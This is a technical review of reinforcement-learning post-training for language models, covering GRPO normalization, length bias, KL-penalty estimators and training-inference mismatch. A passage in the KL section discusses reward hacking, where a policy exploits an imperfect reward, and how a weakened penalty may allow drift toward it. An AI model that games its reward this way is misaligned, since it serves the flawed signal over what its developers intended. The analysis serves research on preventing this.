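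Later work supports MaxRL's gain over many attempts better than its gain on a single attempt. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), MaxRL solved more mathematics problems than REINFORCE when it had many attempts, but fewer on a single attempt (23.99% compared with 24.81%). *ANCORA* (2026) mentions early, uncontrolled runs in which dividing by the mean or by the standard deviation made no large or consistent difference.

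*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) explains why the logarithm need not be the best objective. The paper studies weights of the form $p^{-c}$, where $c=0$ gives REINFORCE, $c=1$ gives $\log p$, and larger values favour hard prompts more. For simplicity, it assumes that each prompt has its own parameters, and it compares updates of equal length. Under these conditions, the best weight for one short step is the slope of the metric the engineer cares about. That slope is 1 for every prompt if the metric is mean accuracy, and $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ if it is pass@k.

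Noise also grows with $c$. Suppose one answer out of 32 is correct. In REINFORCE without a baseline, the multiplier on the average gradient of the correct answers is 1/32 of what it would be if all 32 were correct. At $c=1$ the two multipliers are equal, and at $c=2$ the multiplier with one correct answer is 16.5 times the multiplier with 32. Zheng's argument uses derivations and stylized curves and considers one step at a time, so it doesn't rule out that heavier weights on hard prompts help over a long run, as they did in the image test.

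### Rewards with more than two values

With graded rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can change which answer GRPO favors. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in groups of two, the better answer scores +1 and the worse −1, however large or small the difference in reward. Suppose a safe answer always earns 1, and a risky one earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The risky answer averages 4, but the safe one scores higher in 60% of their comparisons, so GRPO with groups of two shifts probability to the safe answer.

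In large groups, the average update is the gradient of the expected reward μ divided by the reward's standard deviation σ. For right-or-wrong rewards, σ depends only on the probability $p$ of a correct answer, so the update is the gradient of an objective. With three reward levels, μ no longer determines σ. For example, a policy that always earns 0.5 and a policy that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability have the same mean, but their standard deviations are 0 and 0.5. Wherever σ can change while μ stays fixed, $\nabla\mu/\sigma$ fails the cross-derivative test, so in general GRPO's update with graded rewards is not the gradient of any function.

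Dividing by the mean avoids the problem, because $\nabla\mu/\mu$ is always the gradient of $\log\mu$. *Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to extend MaxRL to nonnegative continuous rewards.

The division also weakens the penalty meant to keep the model close to a reference model. Vojnovic and Yun show that a penalty of strength β acts like one of strength βσ. As the model puts more probability on one answer, σ falls, and the penalty weakens relative to the reward.

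Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the better one earns only 0.01 more reward and has a probability of 10% under the reference model. With β = 0.04, a default that Vojnovic and Yun cite, standard training from human feedback with unscaled rewards would raise that probability to 12.5%. Their formula for GRPO with large groups gives 99.9%, and would give the same result if the difference in reward were 1. The objective also depends on where the penalty is applied. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the normalization rescales the penalty if it is part of the reward, but not if the code adds it afterwards.

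### Answers that share an opening

GRPO gives all tokens of an answer the same score, but Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that it behaves like training with a process reward model, which scores each step separately. When several answers in a group begin with the same tokens, their scores add up on those tokens. This has the same effect as giving each shared token the average reward of the answers that contain it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that averages over all tokens in the group.

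In the paper's example, six answers earn rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Those three average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so the opening gets a normalized advantage of −0.22, counted once for each of the three answers. Training makes the opening less likely, even though the best answer in the group starts with it. Shared openings are common, and in one run with groups of six, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had them.

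REINFORCE has the same factor of three. The factor is necessary for following the gradient of expected reward, because an opening that occurs in three answers affects that reward three times as much as an opening that occurs in one. Sullivan and Koller regard the factor as a flaw and divide it out, which moves the update away from that gradient but may still help exploration. Their version beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on small models, many of them within the margin of error. Writing GRPO's update in terms of hidden step rewards does not change its objective.

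### Lucky guesses

Checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish a correct derivation from a lucky guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse. In a group of 16 with a single correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, whether the model reasoned or guessed, compared with 1 in an evenly split group.

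If a model reasons its way to the answer to a four-choice question 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, it is right 32.5% of the time, and more than two thirds of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Guessing can also produce correct answers on problems without listed options. In a common training set of about 7,500 mathematics problems, 56% have answers from a small or limited range, and a program that always answers "2" gets 2.7% right.

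The paper's alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same score and scales the wrong answers' scores so that the group's total is zero. It raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%. The gains were largest on tests with few possible answers, such as SAT mathematics (65.6% to 71.9%). Accuracy on the open-answer MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the average rose by one point.

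The same experiments cast doubt on the explanation. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so it boosts rare correct answers much less, yet it averaged the same 34.2% as GRPO and did worse on AQuA, a multiple-choice test. SignBalance also changes the difficulty weights. In large groups its average update is $\nabla p/(1-p)$, the gradient of $-\log(1-p)$, which gives a prompt at $p$ = 0.99 about a hundred times the weight of one at $p$ = 0.01. Its gains could come from this emphasis on easy prompts as much as from any effect on guessing. REINFORCE also rewards a lucky guess as much as a reasoned answer. That part of the problem comes from the written reward, and the division can only make it larger or smaller.

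## Does the training loss itself favour longer or shorter answers?

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on an answer's length, yet answers often get much longer during training. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Its answers grew steadily longer, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. Part of the growth may instead come from how GRPO calculates its loss. Besides dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, GRPO divides each answer's loss by the number of tokens in the answer.

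### What the division does to the average update

REINFORCE gives every token the full advantage of its answer, while GRPO divides that advantage by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, GRPO weights each token by −0.01 in a 100-token answer and by −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so it pushes down the probability of each token in the short answer ten times as hard. For right answers of the same two lengths with equal advantages, it reinforces each token in the short answer ten times as strongly.

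Write $L$ for an answer's length, $R$ for its reward and $p$ for the probability of a correct answer. Leaving aside clipping and the standard deviation, GRPO's average update for a prompt is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-p}{L}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\text{answer})\Big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R}{L}\Big]-p\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\Big].$$

Without the division, $p$ is an ordinary baseline and averages out. Dividing by $L$ makes the subtracted term $p/L$, which depends on the answer and so does not average out. The result also fails the cross-derivative test, unless $p$ and the average of $1/L$ always change together. GRPO's arcsine objective therefore holds only for versions without this division.

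The effects on right and wrong answers can cancel. Suppose the model writes either 100 or 1,000 tokens and is right half the time at each length. A short answer then has a weight of +0.005 or −0.005 equally often, and a long one has +0.0005 or −0.0005 equally often. Both average zero, so the update favours neither length.

They don't cancel if the text so far shows whether the answer is likely to succeed. Suppose $p$ is 0.5, but the model has made an error that leaves only a 10% chance of success. Stopping at 100 tokens has an average weight of (0.1 − 0.5)/100 = −0.004, while continuing to 1,000 tokens has an average weight of −0.0004. The update therefore favours continuing, even if the extra text doesn't change the chance of success.

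When an answer is going well, dividing by length favours stopping early, even if continuing would make the answer more likely to be right. Suppose the model can stop at 100 tokens with a 90% chance of being right, or check its work up to 1,000 tokens and raise the chance to 95%. The average weights before the division are 0.4 for stopping and 0.45 for checking, so the loss favours checking. Dividing by length changes them to 0.004 and 0.00045, which favours stopping.

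*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes the same problem outside reasoning, in a vision model that outputs a list of objects. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, so the division pushed the model towards listing fewer objects.

### A loss with a fixed divisor

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined five open-source implementations of PPO for language models: trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They report that all five divide the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula contains no such division. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so dividing by length only scales the loss by a constant.

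The corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a fixed number, such as the maximum answer length, and drops the standard deviation. When the model Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with each method, its answers grew longer as the reward rose in both runs. GRPO's answers kept growing after the rise in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

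This comparison changes two things at once, and one of them, dropping the standard deviation, may also affect length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Answers lengthened faster, and stayed longer, when the code divided by the standard deviation. The same growth appeared when models trained only on wrong answers, but not when they trained only on right ones. Some of Dr. GRPO's effect on length may therefore come from dropping the standard deviation.

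### The same question in PPO

PPO's advantages differ from token to token, and λ sets how far back the final reward reaches. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens when the code then averages over the answer. Write $d$ for the final reward minus the critic's last estimate, and suppose the critic's estimate changes by at most ε from one token to the next. Up to a positive factor, the average loss is

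$$-\frac{d}{L(1-\lambda)}+O\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}\Big)\ \text{ for }\lambda<1,\qquad -d+O\Big(\frac{\varepsilon L}{2}\Big)\ \text{ for }\lambda=1.$$

At λ = 0.95, the final reward affects about the last 20 tokens, but the code divides the loss by the number of tokens in the whole answer. With $d$ = −0.5, the main term of the loss is 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 1,000-token one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long answers when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive. At λ = 1, the main term doesn't depend on length, but the possible error grows with it, and they report slower and less stable training.

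The theorem concerns the value of the loss, which is a poor guide to what training does. The answers in a batch are already written, so no gradient step can lower the loss by making them longer. The error term can also exceed the main term. For the 1,000-token answer above, it does so once the critic's estimate moves by more than about 0.0005 per token.

Their first experiment has the same weakness. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer received a reward of −0.5. Answers grew longer and the loss fell, but by their own formula the loss falls whenever negatively rewarded answers get longer, whatever the reason.

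The average update gives better support to their conclusion about negative rewards. If every answer earns the same negative reward, expected reward is the same for every policy, and its gradient is zero. Dividing that penalty by the answer's length makes the update favour long answers, at least until the critic learns to predict the penalty. A λ below 1 has a similar effect even without the division. While the critic's estimates are near zero, λ works like a discount factor, which shrinks the penalty more the later it comes. Using a fixed divisor would therefore not be enough to make PPO neutral to length.

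Fatemi and colleagues also object to the argument about GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They point out that a longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. This is true of the whole answer, but each token still gets only $1/L$ of the weight it has in REINFORCE. Their own theorem on GRPO gives much the same result, since the shorter of two right answers with equal advantage generally gets the stronger push on its first token.

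In a second experiment they continued training on eight mathematics problems that the model could sometimes solve. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model the results were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
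| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

Answers shrank by more than half on average. Accuracy fell slightly on all three mathematics tests and rose on the science test. Fatemi and colleagues chose checkpoints that gave short answers with reasonable accuracy, which exaggerates the shortening. They also didn't test a version without the division, so the table shows that training on solvable problems can shorten answers, but not that the division is the reason.

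### Which average is the biased one?

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, traces the length bias to averaging the loss over all tokens in the batch, which gives long answers more influence than short ones. Verma's remedy is to average within each answer first, which is the division that Liu and colleagues blame for the bias. In an earlier chapter, Verma credits DAPO's token-level loss with fixing a length problem and warns readers that the two passages may look contradictory.

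A group of four answers totalling 2,000 tokens shows what each rule does. Two answers are right and two are wrong, so their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively.

| Answer | Averaging per answer: each token | Averaging per answer: whole answer | Averaging over all tokens: each token | Averaging over all tokens: whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.25 | +0.0005 | +0.05 |
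| Right, 800 tokens | +0.00031 | +0.25 | +0.0005 | +0.40 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.25 | −0.0005 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.25 | −0.0005 | −0.50 |

Verma compares the total weight of whole answers, which is equal only under per-answer averaging, while Liu and colleagues compare the weight of single tokens, which is equal only under all-token averaging. The gradient of expected reward gives every token the full advantage, so a long answer should have a larger total because it contains more choices. Per-answer averaging is therefore the rule that departs from the gradient.

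All-token averaging keeps a weak form of the same bias, because an answer's own length is part of the divisor. If the last answer in the table had 100 tokens instead of 1,000, the group would have 1,100 tokens, and each token would weigh 1.8 times as much. Under per-answer averaging, that answer's tokens would weigh ten times as much. When the code averages over a batch of thousands of answers, one answer hardly changes the total, so the bias nearly vanishes. Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor removes it entirely.

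Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Balanced Aggregation*, which is that all-token averaging can give right and wrong answers unequal total weight. In the table, the weights add up to +0.45 for right answers and −0.55 for wrong ones, because the wrong ones are longer. They call this imbalance a bias, but REINFORCE has it too, and it does not shift the average update. It may still make single updates less stable. Their alternative averages over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of answers of each kind.

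They compared the three rules on two small models and two training sets. All-token averaging had higher peak accuracy than per-answer averaging in three of the four combinations, but lower final accuracy in three. The balanced rule had the highest final accuracy in three. Most of the gaps were under three percentage points, so the theoretically correct choice has no clear advantage in accuracy here.

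Noise is a likely reason. *VL Norm* (2025) finds that the variance of an answer's gradient grows in proportion to its length, and that all-token averaging and the fixed divisor both give relatively noisier updates. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes Dr. GRPO as a tradeoff that reduces bias but increases variance. Per-answer averaging limits the influence of the noisiest answers but distorts the update.

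You can't tell which averaging rule a run used from the library's name alone. Liu and colleagues listed verl among five libraries that divide by answer length, but Huang and colleagues later described averaging over all tokens as its default.

### How large the effect is

The growth in length seems to come mostly from wrong answers. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with GRPO. Right answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers shortened at first and then became much longer, even as they became rarer. A model that learned only from its right answers showed no such growth.

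Learning from wrong answers probably makes those answers longer. The answers that are still wrong late in training come from harder problems, which could also explain part of this pattern. But the model that learned only from right answers improved too, and its wrong answers stayed about as long as its right ones.

Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in answer length to the combination of giving every token an equal share of the credit and scaling that credit by length in the code. But the equal shares do not cause the growth, since REINFORCE also divides credit equally.

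Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, offer the best evidence that the division matters little in GRPO. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on its wrong answers and another only on its right ones, so the opposing effects could not cancel and the bias should be at its strongest. When they limited answers to 8,192 tokens at test time, the first model lost 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and the second lost 3.8. The division could have caused this difference by making the first model wordier, but the losses were almost the same, at 4.9 and 3.7 points, after they removed the length bias. Their conclusions about the two kinds of training didn't change either. However, they report accuracy rather than length for this test, and they capped answers at 8,192 tokens during training, which limits how much any bias could lengthen them.

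Dividing by length can bias training more when something else upsets the balance between right and wrong answers. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one probability ratio for a whole answer, so its clipping drops entire answers from the gradient. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let the ratio rise by 0.25% but fall by only 0.2%, a common kind of asymmetry. Clipping then removes more wrong answers than right ones, so right answers dominate what is left, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones among them.

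They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with both methods, changing only the loss. Its answers grew under GRPO and collapsed to a much shorter length under GSPO. Their own method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division. On text models it produced longer answers than GSPO and higher accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Model | GSPO: tokens | LUSPO: tokens | GSPO: accuracy | LUSPO: accuracy |
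|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the division lengthened answers here but shortened them in Dr. GRPO. The division lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones, so its overall effect on length depends on which of the two is stronger.

Liu, Yin and colleagues say that the bias is "not very significant" in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance. They argue this from the formula and did not train GRPO without the division. The data also affected answer length. When they added harder mathematics problems to the vision model's training, its answers grew under GSPO too, with the division still in place.

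### Longer answers as a sign of reasoning

A rising average length is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero, already produced phrases such as "wait" and "Aha". R1-Zero produced such self-reflection more often, but answers that contained it were not necessarily more accurate.

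Dividing the loss by answer length does not explain all unnecessary length either. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of easy questions during training. Its accuracy stayed level, but its answers kept getting longer. The division must not be the cause here, because nearly all the answers to such questions are right, and among right answers it favours short ones. Training on hard questions could also lengthen answers to easy ones, since the same network produces both. The choice of problems may contribute too. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) points out that training pipelines often filter out easy problems, which leaves a larger share of problems with long solutions.

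However, some of the added length is useful. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with various length penalties and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and its answers exceeded 12,000 tokens. The run without a penalty used all-token averaging, so answers can become very long even without per-answer division.

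They also sampled many answers to each question and checked whether the most frequent one was right. As answers grew longer, the most frequent one was right on more questions, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. Single answers missed the right result more often because they varied more.

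## Does the KL penalty penalize what its formula says?

The objective for training a language model often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With $R$ for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, the stated objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

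The KL divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Several popular training programs estimate it correctly but follow the gradient of a different quantity.

### Two estimates of one number

The exact divergence is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so programs estimate the divergence from the answers they have already sampled, one token at a time. For a sampled token $y$, write $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. The two most common estimates are

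$$K_1=-\log w,\qquad K_3=w-1-\log w.$$

K1 is the quantity inside the average that defines the divergence. It is right on average, but noisy and sometimes negative. K3, which John Schulman proposed in a blog post, adds $w-1$. Under the current policy $w$ averages $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)=1$, so the extra term averages zero and K3 is also right on average. It is never negative and usually varies less. (If the tokens come from an older policy or a slightly different engine, the averages are no longer exact.)

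Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The reference model picks A with probability 0.1 and the current policy picks it with probability 0.5, so the KL divergence is 0.51. K1 is 1.61 when the policy samples A and −0.59 when it samples B, while K3 is 0.81 for A and 0.21 for B. Both estimators average 0.51 over the policy's samples.

### In the reward or in the loss

Code can subtract β times the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, which the policy gradient then handles like any other reward. Or it can add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it automatically. Automatic differentiation holds the sampled token fixed, so the resulting gradient omits the effect of θ on which tokens the policy samples.

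By the product rule, the gradient of an estimate's average has one part for each placement:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[K]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{in the reward}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla K\big]}_{\text{in the loss}}.$$

For K1, the loss part is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but, on average, no penalty. The reward part is then the whole gradient, so K1 in the reward is correct.

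For K3, the loss part is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-w)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's tokens instead of the policy's. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this effect incidental. It comes entirely from the term $w-1$, which is there only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave K3 right on average but double the pull towards the reference. (Papers disagree about which direction to call "forward" and which "reverse".)

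In the two-token example, let $\pi_\theta(A)$ be the logistic function of a single parameter. The table gives the average gradient of each version. In every row, the policy gives A a higher probability than the reference does, so a positive gradient moves the policy back toward the reference and a negative one moves it further away.

| Reference's probability of A | Policy's probability of A | K1 in reward (correct) | K1 in loss | K3 in loss | K3 in reward |
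|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.73 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.44 |

When the policy is close to the reference, K3 in the loss is almost exactly right. Further away, it is too weak when the policy has come to favor a token that the reference rarely uses, and too strong when the policy has nearly stopped using a token that the reference often uses. In the last row, 99% of its gradient comes from the 1% of samples that are B, so the corrections during training would be rare and large.

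Putting K3 in the reward gives the wrong sign in the last row. The penalty there is 45 for sampling B and 0.2 for sampling A, so the policy learns to avoid B even more, although the reference picks B half the time.

Each token in an answer also affects the tokens after it, so the correct gradient weights each token by the sum of K1 from that token to the end of the answer. When K1 is in the reward, the algorithm can include this sum the same way it includes other later rewards, but a loss computed token by token leaves it out.

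### Where training settles

Both directions of the divergence are zero only when the policy equals the reference, but they balance a reward at different points. Suppose A earns 1, B earns 0, and the reference picks A 1% of the time. Tang and Munos give the best policy for each direction. It is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$ for the stated objective and equal to $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda-R)$ for the reversed one, where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probability of A then becomes:

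| β | Stated objective | Reversed divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

With a strong penalty, the reversed version lets a rare but well-rewarded answer become far more common than the penalty in the formula would, while with a weak penalty it preserves more of the alternative answers. Adjusting β therefore can't make the two penalties equivalent in general.

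### *A Comedy of Estimators*

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all four combinations on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1 and sampled every batch from the current policy. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and, outside the training domain, on college physics, chemistry and biology.

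| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in loss | Biased (opposite direction) | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the stable runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as the derivation predicts. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, probably because of the added noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and noise caused the collapses with K3 in the reward. The two-token example offers a more specific explanation, in which the sign reverses once the policy has drifted far enough, and the penalty then pushes it further from the reference policy.

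Of the two stable configurations, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on the sciences. For Llama, they were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat K3 in the loss alone.

These comparisons use the same β, but that does not make the penalties equally strong. Scores rose as β fell in both stable configurations, and in a separate test on code reasoning, training without any penalty did best. K1 in the reward may therefore have scored higher partly because it constrained the model less. Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss kept the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, lower, but they don't think this directly explains the scores.

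A penalty was more useful when the training data came from an older version of the policy. In those runs, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, even though none of the four gradients is exactly right in that setting.

### GRPO's choice and later repairs

Early training from human feedback with PPO put K1 in the reward. GRPO made it common to put K3 in the loss instead, and the stated reason for choosing K3 was its accuracy as an estimate. Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's penalty acts as the opposite divergence, and they consider it unclear whether this was intended.

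If the penalty were moved back into the reward, GRPO would rescale it by the standard deviation, as described earlier. Later recipes mostly fix the loss instead.

DeepSeek (2025), which had introduced GRPO, changed the penalty for DeepSeek-V3.2 by multiplying K3 by the probability ratio between the current policy and the one that sampled the token. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had proposed the same weight to correct for tokens from an older policy. The weight also helps when the two policies are identical. The ratio is then 1, but its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so differentiating the product gives both terms of the product rule. In the second row of the table above, these terms are 0.15 and 0.40, which add up to the correct 0.55.

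Another fix uses K2, which is half the square of K1. K2 is a poor estimate of the divergence, averaging 0.73 in the two-token example, where the divergence is 0.51. But its gradient is $K_1\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so putting K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a hybrid that has K3's value and K2's gradient.

Hugging Face's GRPO trainer now omits the penalty by default by setting β to 0, according to the *TRL documentation*. Hugging Face also lists a recipe in the style of DeepSeek-R1 with β = 0.001. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in domains such as mathematics.

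### How much extra drift the wrong gradient allows

Developers often rely on the penalty for safety as well as stability. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues) describes a KL penalty relative to the model from supervised training as a current remedy for reward hacking. The reasoning is that an imperfect reward does less damage if the policy stays near a model that people already trust.

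Reward hacking may well involve answers that the reference model almost never gives, and K3 in the loss is too weak for these answers. The correct weight on a sampled token, $-\log w$, keeps growing as the token becomes less likely under the reference, but K3's weight, $1-w$, never exceeds 1. When the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, K3 supplies less than a third of the correct pull back toward the reference. A developer who reuses a β that worked with K1 in the reward can therefore get a looser constraint than expected.

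The best direct evidence comes from *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, in which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics with β = 0.5. Both models drifted further from the reference with K3 in the loss than with K2. With K1 in the loss, the smaller model's training was nearly indistinguishable from training without a penalty. The larger model suddenly drifted further than it did without a penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the noise.

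The tighter constraint did not improve accuracy, however. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.6% on mathematics benchmarks with K2, 31.4% with K3 and 41.4% with no penalty. The correct gradient gave slightly lower accuracy than the incorrect one here, but higher accuracy in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The two studies use different models, β values and penalty placements, and neither compares accuracy at the same measured divergence.

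Tang and Munos made that comparison by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at the same divergence, presumably because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two update directions are nearly the same. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one using only the divergence, which was large at the start. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while K3 in the loss made little progress. Including each token's effect on later tokens improved the result further.

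The experiments support the claim that K1 in the loss does not restrain the policy. They show that K3 in the loss restrains it more weakly in some runs and fails seriously only far from the reference. The link to reward hacking is still an inference, because these studies trained models on checkable tasks or on imitation and did not measure whether the extra drift led to more hacking.

Measuring the divergence during training would reveal drift that β alone can't, but K3 can also estimate it poorly. In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues with two bell curves, the policy's curve was a fifth as wide as the reference's, and the true divergence was 1.13. In four of their runs with 10,000 samples each, K1 averaged 1.13 every time, while K3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98. K3 depends heavily on rare samples from regions where the policy has little probability left, so it can underestimate the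 divergence when the policy has become much narrower than the reference.

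## What if the answers are sampled from a slightly different policy than the one being trained?

The KL estimates in the previous section are right on average only if the answers come from the policy being trained. In most language model training, the answers come from a slightly different policy, because one program generates them and another computes the gradients.

Generating answers is the slow part of training because a model produces one token at a time. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that spent about 80% of each training iteration generating answers. Developers therefore use an inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, to generate them. A training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, then processes whole answers in parallel to compute the gradient, and the system copies the new weights back to the inference engine. Even with identical weights, the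 two engines give the same token different probabilities. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can change the total. BF16, the 16-bit number format common in training, keeps 8 significant binary digits. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 2 at once gives 258. Another 16-bit format, FP16, keeps 11 digits and gives 258 both ways, but covers a smaller range of values.

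The two engines run different kernels (the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor), which add numbers in different orders. The order can also depend on how many answers the engine is processing at once.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding differences because a router sends each token to a few subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny difference can change which experts it picks. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the engines' outputs on an ordinary (dense) model and a mixture-of-experts model. In the dense model, the differences were small and consistent with rounding. In the mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large, and large differences became more common as the engines used different experts in more layers.

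The same disagreement matters more for an uncertain token. If the training engine gives a token twice the odds that the inference engine does, a training probability of 0.1 is 1.9 times the inference probability, but a training probability of 0.99 is only 1.01 times the inference probability.

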